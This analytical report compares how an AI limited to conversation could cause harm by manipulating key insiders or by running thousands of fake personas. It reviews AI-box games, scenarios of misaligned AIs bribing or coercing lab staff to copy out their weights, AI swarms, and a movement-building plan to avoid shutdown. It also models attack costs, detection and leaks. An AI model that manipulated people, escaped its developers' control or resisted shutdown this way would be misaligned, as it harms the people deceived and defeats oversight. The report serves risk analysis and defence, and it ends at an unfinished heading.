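# Manipulating a few well-placed people or running thousands of fake personas: two strategies for an AI that can only converse

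## Two ways a system that can only talk could cause large effects

An informational-only AI affects the world only through what it communicates to people. It has no body and cannot break into computers itself, so any effect beyond the conversation depends on a person acting on what it communicates. Such a system could still do a great deal of damage. It could manipulate a few people whose positions give them unusual power. It could also operate thousands of fake identities to influence large numbers of people, or to influence the officials and companies that respond to large numbers of people. The two strategies differ in how likely defenders are to notice them, how much they cost, and how often humans have already used them successfully.

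### What the assumption excludes and what it leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied an earlier, narrower version of this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An "Oracle" is an AI whose designers confine it and let it only answer questions. They pointed out that even if the confinement is perfect, people read the answers and act on them. An Oracle might gain more control by feigning benevolence, blackmailing or bribing people, or giving answers whose consequences its users fail to foresee. It need not lie to influence events. In a toy simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that investors and customers respond to an Oracle's profit forecasts, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 once the public has read a forecast of 6.

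One of their remedies was to restrict the Oracle to a short list of safe answers, in the extreme case just yes or no. They also warned that two Oracles could give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. An informational-only AI has no such restriction. It has internet access, can speak and appear on video as well as write, and can hold many conversations at once, using in one what it learned in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, gives some idea of how well such an AI could pass for human. In one study it cites, after five-minute conversations, people mistook text from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, for human writing 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Output that combined video, sound and text seems to have been easier to spot than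 text or sound alone.

This analysis leaves out computer intrusion so that it can examine influence through people by itself. That influence matters because even a company that has secured every machine it owns still employs people who answer messages. The exclusion is an assumption, not a description of current systems. The same review records that in November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion.

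The lack of a body is a more natural limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that until robots become as dexterous and as common as people, an AI acting against human wishes would need humans for anything physical. Money weakens this limit considerably. The central argument of *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is that an AI that hires people through online labour platforms can do through them whatever they can do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose that launched in February 2026. AI agents can hire people through its software interface and pay them through escrow. Within two weeks, by its own count, the site had 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. Registered workers haven't necessarily completed any jobs, but the listings include physical errands such as taking a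 photograph or attending a meeting in person.

The definition of an informational-only AI allows it to be given money, earn it, or get it by deceiving someone, but does not assume at the outset that it has done any of these. Once the system has money, it can pay for some of the help it would otherwise have to get by talking, and getting help starts to look like ordinary hiring.

### One clerk, or a thousand supporters

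An AI could pose as a senior colleague to a payments clerk who has authority to release large transfers at a mid-sized manufacturer. After several days of messages and one call, the clerk releases a single payment to the wrong account. The clerk is a high-leverage insider, a person whose single decision or access can cause far larger effects than an ordinary person's. Other examples are a volunteer who maintains widely used software and an official who signs permits. Security professionals call the technique social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, money or information.

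Mass impersonation means operating many identities that pass as separate humans, whether invented or copied from real people. Suppose a ministry asks for public comment on a proposal to loosen a labelling rule. An AI operates a thousand personas, each with its own name, history and accounts. They write to the ministry, and they talk to one another and to real people on social media. Officials conclude that the public wants the change.

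*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a sophisticated version of this strategy, the malicious AI swarm. A swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied tones, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Schroeder and colleagues expect that a single adversary could run thousands of personas this way. Social media companies have long removed networks of accounts that hide who runs them and act together, which they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Those older networks relied on repetition, fixed scripts and schedules that people set by hand. Schroeder and colleagues think the combination of scale with variety and quick adaptation is new, though they say much of the harm depends on how platforms are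 designed and what business models reward.

The two invented cases aim at different things. The manufacturer's payment requires one act by one clerk, who already has the authority to make it. The size of the loss depends on that authority, and no one else has to be persuaded. The campaign for the rule change doesn't depend on a single act. It can succeed by slightly influencing many real people, so that some of them write in, vote differently or stop objecting. It can also succeed while influencing almost none of them, if officials mistake a thousand personas for a thousand citizens.

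Creating that false impression of numbers takes much less persuasive skill. Schroeder and colleagues describe how apparently independent voices can create an illusion of majority agreement, and they argue that people revise their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. A crowd's judgement is informative only to the extent that its members judge independently, so a thousand personas run by one operator are only as informative as a single opinion, however good their arguments are.

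An AI can combine the two strategies. It might surround the clerk with several personas who vouch for each other, or have thousands of personas converge on one official or journalist. Schroeder and colleagues warn of this kind of harassment driving its targets out of public life. The useful distinction is whether success depends on a particular person's authority or on numbers, real or apparent. Security economists make a related distinction between a targeted attack, which takes effort for each person approached, and a scalable attack, which takes hardly any more effort as the number of people grows. Cheap machine conversation may blur that distinction.

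### Persuasion, deception, inducement and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds no agreed definition of manipulation. Some philosophers treat it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Each account has trouble with familiar cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, for instance, a guilt trip hardly qualifies, since the target usually knows what is happening.

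It is more practical to assess threats by asking what changes in the person's situation or beliefs. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) classifies attacks by an AI on the staff of the company that runs it, and four terms drawn from its scheme apply equally well to outsiders. Persuasion is changing what a person believes or values through argument or rhetoric, so that they act willingly. Deception is leading a person to a false belief that causes them to act, either by saying something untrue or by leaving out what would correct it. Inducement is offering a reward for the act. Coercion is threatening harm if the person refuses.

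All four can be done by text or voice. Without money, inducement depends on promises, and a promise that the system cannot keep is also deception. Coercion needs leverage, such as compromising information, which an AI could find in public sources or draw out of the person over many conversations. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing other AI agents, says that deception requires spotting what the target cannot independently verify and keeping a false story consistent. The story told to the clerk has to hold up under close questioning by somebody who knows the company. Few people will question any one of the thousand personas closely, but the personas' stories must be consistent with one another.

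The attack on the clerk is mostly deception about who is asking, perhaps with some pressure added. In the ministry's case, each persona might offer only sound arguments and true facts, so the only deception would be about how many people are speaking.

Researchers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation, but they exclude coercion, which Dassanayake and colleagues include. Akbulut and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, and they called the result "persuasive" efficacy because honest argument and manipulative tactics could both have contributed to it. A high persuasion score in an experiment is therefore weak evidence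 of deception.

### Detection, resources and precedent

Three yardsticks allow a comparison between strategies with such different aims.

Detection covers how likely someone who can intervene is to find out, and how soon. When the system approaches an insider, the main exposure is reporting risk, the chance that the person refuses and tells someone who can act on it. One sceptical clerk with a good security team may end the attempt. A persona campaign can survive many sceptics, because a member of the public who suspects a fake account often has no one useful to tell. Its weakness is linkage, which means that personas share traces, so discovering one exposes others. As Schroeder and colleagues explain, detection tools already look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and more varied personas would leave fewer such similarities to find.

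When a scheme is discovered matters as much as how likely it is to be discovered. If the company discovers the fraud a week after the clerk's transfer, the money may be gone, but if the ministry discovers the personas before it decides, it can discount their comments and the campaign fails. Exposure does not always undo a mass campaign, though. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may even welcome it, because knowing that fake personas are circulating also confuses people.

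Resources are whatever a strategy uses: money, time, computing, accounts, and knowledge of the people involved. Generating text takes an AI few resources in either strategy, but each also needs something scarcer. To manipulate the clerk, the system needs to know how the company approves payments and whom the clerk trusts. To run the personas, it needs accounts that the platforms don't remove, and an audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

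Precedents, meaning cases where humans have done the same thing, help us avoid dismissing a route that ordinary criminals use every week or taking seriously one that has only ever worked in fiction. But the human operators had bodies, usually money, and often malicious software, so we need to check whether a precedent relied on these before applying it to a system that can only converse.

### Three tests for a human precedent

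*Was all contact remote?* A case fails this test if a swindler dined with the victim or a recruiter handed over an envelope, because those acts require a body. Letters, telephone calls, email and video calls pass, since an informational-only AI could in principle have made the same contact.

A campaign that bought advertising before it had any effect needed a budget, so an AI that starts with no money could not have copied it directly. A troll farm, an office whose staff are paid to run fake accounts, spends part of its budget on writing, which an AI can do itself. The reach that advertising buys is harder to replace.

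*Did a deceived person, rather than malware, do the decisive act?* Many break-ins begin when somebody opens a file and a malicious program then does the damage. The definition excludes these as computer intrusion. When the clerk uses their own authority to send the payment, the decisive act is human. In the ministry's case, the decisive act is the officials' decision to treat the comments as public opinion, or the choices of the real people whom the personas swayed.

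A precedent that passes all three tests shows that communication was enough for a human in that case, but not that an AI would do as well. The human may have had a legal identity, years of experience in the target's trade, or an accomplice with a bank account to receive the proceeds. The money in the invented transfer also has to arrive somewhere. If a precedent fails a test, the failure shows what an AI would have to acquire first. Failing only the test about money is less reassuring now that people can sign up to work for software.

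### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments and scenarios can show that a route is conceivable and what it would require, but they give little evidence of how often it would succeed. Models show which quantities matter most, given their assumptions. Case histories prove that something happened, but only cases that came to light can be studied. Statistics give a sense of scale but probably undercount, since victims of AI-driven fraud often don't report it out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, but researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, so they measure effects when little is at stake and extrapolate. Outside the laboratory, people also lose more by being wrong and hear more competing voices. Observations of AI systems acting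 on real people are the most direct evidence but still the scarcest.

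## What writers on AI risk have argued for each strategy

People were arguing about AIs that can only talk long before anyone could test one. Their arguments differ most in how persuasive the AI has to be. Some require it to be more persuasive than any human, while others require only ordinary human skill in a system that can run a great many copies at once.

### A single gatekeeper

People worried about advanced AI have often proposed sealing it in a computer that can communicate only with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that somebody must still be able to let it out, and that a mind faster and better than ours would find the words to persuade them. In 2002 he tested this on two people who found it hard to imagine any words that would sway them. He played the AI and they played the gatekeeper, over text chat for at least two hours. He would owe them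 $10 or $20 if they held out, but both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reported three more games for higher stakes, of which he won the first and lost the other two.

Five games between humans, with the conversations kept secret, prove very little, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote after the second game are more informative. The gatekeeper had sole power to release the AI and the recognised right to do so, and could not consult anyone. If the AI player claimed to have handed over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper had to accept that the cure worked. In a real institution, people can check a claim or ask a colleague.

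Another rule made the AI player's task harder. He won only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to free the AI, so trickery didn't count. Yudkowsky's games therefore tested a harder kind of persuasion than most social engineering requires. The payments clerk in the earlier example, for instance, never knowingly agrees to anything harmful. Yudkowsky acknowledged that where security was lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone.

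### Human-level skill and many copies

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" that a vastly intelligent AI might have, along with hacking, strategy, weapons research and the rapid creation of wealth. Holden Karnofsky summarises the list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. An AI with Bostrom's power of manipulation could presumably persuade almost any insider to help it, but this argument assumes an ability that sceptics doubt. Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on that ability.

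Karnofsky's argument starts with an AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing than running it. He adapts figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

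Karnofsky then supposes that the copies cooperate against humans. They could earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. The allies could rent buildings and servers, and because these would officially be human property, the authorities would struggle to detect the danger. The AIs might also use threats to win the cooperation of political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Karnofsky concludes that the AIs' lack of bodies would give humans little protection, since we would also worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

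Parts of Karnofsky's scenario use hacking, robots and weapons, which an AI that can only converse does not have, but such an AI could still recruit allies. Having many copies helps because they can study and approach many candidates and need only a few to agree. But it doesn't make any particular candidate more willing, and everyone who refuses may tell someone. The promise of good treatment under AI rule is also least convincing at the start, when the AI has no allies, because it is worth something only to people who already expect the AIs to win. Karnofsky makes a good case that some people would help, but a weaker one that people in decisive positions would.

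Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, would probably try to manipulate one group of insiders, the employees of the company that develops it. They think it would probably succeed within a few years if companies don't prepare, and that the results could be catastrophic.

These employees are attractive targets partly because they can widen the system's access or copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it can run outside the company's control. They are also easy to reach. Staff at every level would consult the AI as part of their jobs, and it could learn about each of them while being useful. Much of the work is too technical for others to check easily, and commercial rivalry is a ready excuse for haste. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that a few very ambitious employees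 might accept a bribe. Others might help in good faith because they have come to believe that the system deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions wrong it. Colleagues and monitoring programs might be unable to tell the manipulation from helpful advice.

The evidence for the first two steps is thin. The claim that an AI would try rests heavily on tests, including simulations in which a model resorted to blackmail. The claim that it would succeed rests on debates, quizzes and laboratory tasks in which the participants had little to lose. Dassanayake and colleagues concede that no model had yet carried out a sophisticated manipulation attack in the real world, but argue that even modest probabilities deserve attention when the outcome could be catastrophic. That is a sound reason to take precautions, though it doesn't make the attack more likely to work. Most of the advantages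 they describe belong to an AI that is already the employee's trusted assistant. An outside system writing to the same employee as a stranger would have to build that trust first.

Military coups give some idea of how many insiders would be enough. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The report is mainly about people using AI to seize power, often by replacing soldiers with machines, so it does not show that an AI could talk a battalion into mutiny. Successful coups are also a biased sample, because many small plots presumably failed.

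Forethought explains that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail, which discourages resistance. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. A few insiders can therefore be enough if many other people believe that those around them won't resist, and mass impersonation is well suited to spreading that belief.

### Manufactured crowds and movements

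Schroeder and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint later appeared in *Science*, base their warning about swarms of AI personas on five capabilities:

- The personas can adapt to local conditions on their own and synchronise periodically with a central controller.
- The agents can map social networks and enter vulnerable communities with appeals suited to each.
- They can evade detectors designed for cruder bots.
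- They can try out many versions of a message on live audiences and quickly spread the ones that work.
- They can stay in a community around the clock for long periods, gradually changing how its members talk and what they regard as normal.

Schroeder and colleagues infer that swarms of fake personas could not only fake a consensus but also keep groups from agreeing by telling each community a different story, and fill the web with material that later AI models learn from. In the extreme case, swarms could erode trust in courts and electoral commissions until the public would accept a postponed election.

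Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" because they depend on people and platforms as well as on AI. They expect less damage if people grow sceptical of unverified content, move to smaller groups or return to accountable news outlets. Platforms lose money if disgusted users leave, which gives them a reason to intervene, but they may prefer to keep the problem tolerable rather than end it.

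The best-known precedent, the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff made its work slower and more expensive than it would be with AI. But this answer helps only if a shortage of labour held the campaign back. If most people had no reason to care what strangers thought, adding more strangers may achieve little. Rapid testing has a similar weakness, because an operator can see within minutes which posts attract replies but would find it much harder to tell which ones changed a vote.

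*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post that its author labels "very uncertain", makes a bolder case for persuading many people and compares this with manipulating insiders. The post imagines an AI that is good at shaping beliefs but cannot seize physical infrastructure without a serious risk of being shut down, which is possible because it runs in one large data centre. The AI could try to win over the people in charge of it, but winning over only some of them might split the company, so it would have to win over all the important ones at nearly the same time. Even then, legislators, an angry public or a foreign government could force a shutdown.

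The post concludes that building a movement would be safer, because a movement gives many people a stake in keeping the AI running. Followers could have different motives, including devotion, profit and the belief that resistance is hopeless. Each gain in support would make the next one less risky.

This argument holds only if AI stays at an intermediate level for a long time, since a more capable system would have quicker options. It also requires one AI to be well ahead of the rest. If many developers had comparable systems, at least one system would probably try something faster. The author thought this condition was far from met, and gave it two out of ten. A movement is also public, which seems a strange choice for an AI trying to avoid alarm. The author replies that people notice open threats more readily than slow changes of opinion, and that companies may tolerate enthusiasm that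 makes them money.

An AI could recruit for the movement without fake personas, however, by working under its own name as an adviser or companion to millions of users. The case for influencing large numbers of people therefore doesn't necessarily support using fake personas.

### Whether people are hard to persuade

Only Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments require superhuman persuasion. Karnofsky's requires human-level skill and many copies of the AI, and a swarm of personas could succeed with even less skill per conversation. The forum post cites political leaders who started with nothing and changed a nation's values, so building a movement is at least humanly possible. Doubts about superhuman persuasion therefore don't undermine most of these arguments. A stronger objection is that ordinary persuasion achieves less than people suppose.

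Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, defended this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argues from evolution that communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit on average. If listening usually did harm, people would have evolved to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, usually ignore someone who points to help them find something. Humans can accept far more from others because they check who is speaking and whether the claim is plausible, which Mercier calls "open vigilance". He maintains that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never cause large changes in public opinion, and that people err more often by rejecting true information than by accepting false information.

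Mercier's argument is about averages, so it allows for rare, expensive mistakes. A clerk who acts on a thousand genuine requests is right to trust colleagues in general but can still lose a fortune on the next one. The clerk also thinks they are doing their job, so they aren't acting against their interests as they understand them. Mercier's objection doesn't apply to the fake commenters at the ministry either, because their campaign can succeed without changing any citizen's opinion. His objection is strongest against the idea that a swarm or a movement could change what a whole population believes.

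Mercier thinks people ignore mass messages partly because they often can't tell where the information comes from and can't argue with the sender, and that they are more open in conversation. In experiments with logic puzzles, people gave up strongly held wrong answers quite easily once they heard a good argument. A conversational AI may therefore be an exception, because it can argue with each person separately. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems can beat skilled human persuaders. Doing so in an experiment is still much easier than getting someone to act against their own interests. Humans have practised persuasion, and resistance to it, for as long as they have had language, so AI may take longer to become overwhelmingly good at persuasion than at a field like mathematics.

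A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, accepts that people believe what it benefits them to believe but draws the opposite conclusion, because people benefit from believing an AI adviser that is usually right. The post describes a busy politician who once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. A remark by the chief of staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents seem to support the claim, but all of them trace back to the same AI. The AI only has to get one slightly surprising falsehood accepted among many surprising truths, rather than convince anyone that one plus one is three.

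That takes only modest persuasive skill, but the scenario's other assumptions are demanding: the AI outperforms people at every task they can do remotely, officials depend on it for much of what they read, and nobody has taken precautions. A competing AI might expose the lie, or the politician might check the claim. According to the post, few officials would be likely to check, because those who distrusted their AI would work more slowly than rivals who trusted it. Like the scenario about employees of AI companies, this one involves an AI that people have already chosen to use. A persona approaching the same politician from outside would need to give months of good advice before it had comparable influence.

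### When no single person can decide

Institutions often divide authority so that no one person can act alone. Many companies, for example, require two people to approve a large payment. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If three officials must all agree to something, and an AI has an independent one-in-five chance of persuading each of them, it would persuade all three less than one time in a hundred, and any of them could report it.

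Yudkowsky's games did not include this protection. He suggested versions with a committee, including one in which the AI could speak privately to each member and the members could report those conversations to one another, but he left other people to run them.

The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes that the officials judge separately, which they may not do in practice. If the second official signs because the first one did, the AI mainly has to persuade the first. Three officials briefed by the same AI are not independent either, so dividing authority among officials protects an institution only to the extent that they have separate sources of information.

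Requiring several people to agree before anything happens protects against action better than against delay. An AI that wants to stop a new safety rule or hold up an investigation needs to persuade only one of them.

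## Models of cost, reach and exposure

Besides being persuasive, an attacker has to find suitable people, pay for failed attempts, and finish before anyone intervenes. Security economists have modelled the first two problems, and elementary probability covers much of the third. Most of the numbers below are invented or rough, so they can't predict how often either strategy would work, but they do show which quantities decide the outcome. The cost of talking is often not one of these quantities, even though it is the cost AI reduces most.

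### Why targeted attackers need valuable, visible victims

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm although many neglect basic precautions. He compared Carl, an attacker who runs scalable attacks such as spam, with Klara, who runs targeted ones.

Klara and Carl earn rewards in the same way. If an attacker reaches N people, a fraction Y of them succumb, and each victim is worth V on average, the reward is N × Y × V, so doubling the reach doubles the reward. It also doubles Klara's costs. Carl's costs rise by much less, because a second million emails costs little once he has set up the first million, so his profit more than doubles. Herley concluded in a talk, quoted in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, that "in that case, you attack everyone as often as possible."

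In Herley's example, a spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same $2,800, an attacker who targets people individually and values her time at the minimum wage could spend an hour on each of 386 people, while the spammer reaches almost a million times as many.

To earn as much as Carl, Klara must make up for that gap with a higher success rate, more valuable victims, or both. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people, but each of Klara's victims is worth 1,000 times as much as his, she needs only ten times his success rate. A higher success rate is rarely enough by itself. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalising a fraudulent email raised the share of people who fell for it from 16% to 72%, a factor of only 4.5. Herley's figures for the spam campaign imply that personalisation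 would be worth doing only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email.

Klara therefore needs value to be concentrated in a few people, and she needs to be able to identify them. In the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. That figure seems much too low, but his argument depends only on wealth being very unequally distributed. Authority inside organisations is distributed at least as unequally. Most employees of the manufacturer in the earlier example can't release a large payment, and the job titles of those who can are often public.

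### When most people are not worth approaching

Being valuable doesn't make someone a good target. Herley (2012) remarks in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a sure way to get rich. He calls a person viable if attacking them would succeed and yield a profit. Attackers can't tell in advance who is viable, so they waste some effort on people who yield nothing.

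Suppose that a fraction d of the population is viable, that each viable person brings a net gain of G, and that each attempt on anyone else loses C. Attacking everybody pays only if the gains, d × G, exceed the losses, (1 − d) × C. Rearranged, the condition is:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, a success must bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

Attackers can do better if they rank people by how promising they look and approach only those near the top. Herley works through a case in which a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure and the attacker, shown one viable person and one who isn't, picks the viable one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is viable, the attacker profits most by approaching about 82% of the viable people. When one in a hundred is viable, that share falls to 34%, because going further down the list would bring in too many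 people who aren't viable. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

The decline gets steeper as viable people get rarer. If one person in 100,000 were viable, a country of 200 million would contain 2,000 viable targets. If a success were worth 100 times the cost, the most profitable strategy would reach about 80 of them.

If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, an attacker can profit on average even when only about one person in a thousand on the list is viable. But at $20 an attempt, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first victim. Learning from experience is also hard, because working out what viable people have in common requires many examples of them, which the attacker lacks.

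If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find traits that are about 500 times as common among viable targets as among other people. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, compares this with mammograms. After decades of research and millions of examples, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has cancer as one who doesn't.

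This explains the title of the 2012 paper. Sending the first email costs the scammer almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes hours. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune drives away people who would have replied, wasted the scammer's time and then backed out. A more believable story would attract more replies and more victims but make less money.

### What changes when conversation is cheap

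Many attacks that work on one person have never been worth trying on a million. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account, which might occasionally work. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would have cost far more than the information was worth. An AI that can read what people post about themselves and talk to each of them removes much of that cost.

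Suppose each failed conversation costs a human swindler $50 in time and each success brings in $5,000. Attacking everyone is profitable if at least about 1% of people are viable. If an AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, it is profitable if at least one person in 10,000 is viable. The attacker then no longer needs the absurd story, because he can afford to talk to people who will probably see through the fraud. Sceptical people, whom scammers used to leave alone to save time, then have to rely on their scepticism for protection.

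This calculation omits the risk that an insider who refuses may also alert the security team, which can warn everyone else with the same authority. Herley assumes that internet criminals run a negligible risk of being caught, so a failed attempt wastes only effort. Suppose instead that 10% of failed approaches lead to an alert, and that each alert costs the attacker $2,000 in lost opportunities. That adds $200 to the average cost of failure. The human swindler now needs about 4.8% of targets to be viable, and the AI needs about 3.9%. The two thresholds are close, even though the AI's conversations are a hundred times cheaper, because alerts account for most of the cost of failure.

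Herley suggested that defenders could plant decoys, which look like promising targets but only waste the attacker's time. This would achieve little against an AI with time to spare. A decoy that reports every approach would still harm the attacker, so reporting becomes the more valuable part of the defence when conversation takes little effort.

Getting paid is a separate obstacle. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore depend on "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and pass the money on by an irreversible one, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. He argues that a shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than a shortage of stolen passwords does. An AI might also recruit mules by conversation, but each mule is another person who may become suspicious.

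Low costs also attract competition. Herley observes that once attackers can mass-produce something, such as stolen passwords, its price falls. If many criminals could hold convincing conversations for almost nothing, people would be approached far more often, and companies would have a stronger reason to stop acting on messages alone. Cheap conversation may therefore benefit the earliest attackers most.

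### The running cost of 10,000 personas

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 personas, and each reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 a month. Suppose also that the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. These are round numbers for illustration, not any company's list price.

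Each month, the personas together read 5 billion tokens, which costs $10,000, and write 500 million, which costs $5,000. The total is $15,000, or $1.50 per persona. Each persona writes about 37,500 words. Paying people $7.25 an hour to write as much as all the personas, at 1,000 words an hour, would cost about $2.7 million.

The bill is proportional to the prices, so at five times the price it would be $75,000. Under the assumption about reading, a persona that writes 500 short messages a month can read only 1,000 tokens before each one, which must cover its own life story, what it remembers about the other person, and the conversation so far. If it read 10,000 tokens each time, reading alone would cost the operator $100,000 a month. Long relationships therefore cost more than brief comments, although providers often charge less for text that a model has read before.

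The sum also leaves out:

- accounts that the platforms accept, and replacements for those they remove, at whatever fake accounts cost on the market
- voice, images and video
- drafts that the system discards, and the work of coordinating the personas and checking that their stories agree
- any payment to bring the messages to people's attention

The last item may be the largest, since distribution often costs more than production (see the first section). There may also be a less obvious risk of exposure. If all 10,000 personas use one provider's model through one customer account, a provider that notices what the customer is doing can stop them all at once.

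Even a conversation with an insider in which the AI read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 over several weeks would cost only $3. The persona operator's monthly budget would pay for 5,000 such conversations, and almost no company has that many people who can release a large payment. An AI using the insider strategy would therefore run out of suitable people, or of people who haven't been warned, long before it ran out of money for tokens.

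### How exposure grows with the number of people who know

Many secrets come out because someone who knows them talks. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how this risk grows with the size of a conspiracy, in order to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that each of N conspirators has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. The probability that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of leaks, so the probability of exposure within t years is:

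L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>])

He estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis study, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. The surveillance case gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a value 60 times higher. At the lowest value, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the FBI value, the same formula gives a limit of about 42 people.

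The original paper contained a mistake in the cases where the number of conspirators changes over time. It multiplied the current rate of leaks by all the years that had passed, so the probability of exposure fell as conspirators died. Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that a secret cannot become secret again. Statisticians had published methods for handling changing risks in 1972, as Richard Tol noted in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016). Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with a sum over time:

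L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> [1 − (1 − p)<sup>N(u)</sup>] du)

His results for conspiracies of constant size did not change.

Even with the correction, the formula allows for no more than one leak per unit of time on average, however many people know the secret, because the term in square brackets can never exceed 1. The answer for large groups therefore depends on whether one counts in years or weeks. In 2016 Grimes counted in years and found that 714,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposing a hidden cancer cure within 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and found that 887,000 would reach the same probability in 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit, which makes almost no difference for groups of a few hundred.

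The data are a bigger weakness. Robbins objects that Grimes had only three examples and guessed how many people were involved in each. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, when perhaps only tens or hundreds knew, which makes p too low. Using only exposed secrets makes p too high. Nobody can say which error is larger because, as Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), nobody can count the secrets that people have kept. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim, and that people don't always believe a leak.

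Grimes's N includes only people who know enough to expose the deception. The payments clerk doesn't know there is a secret, and a persona isn't a person, so neither counts. The formula does apply to a troll farm's human staff. If 400 people knowingly worked at one for five years, the probability of a leak would be under 1% at the lowest value of p and about 37% at the highest. An AI that ran the same personas would avoid that risk, but the estimates are too far apart to tell whether this is a large advantage or a trivial one. If the AI recruited human allies who knew what they were helping, as Karnofsky imagines, they would count toward N.

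Both strategies therefore need their own models of exposure, based on reporting risk for insiders and on linkage for personas.

### Succeeding with an insider before anyone reports it

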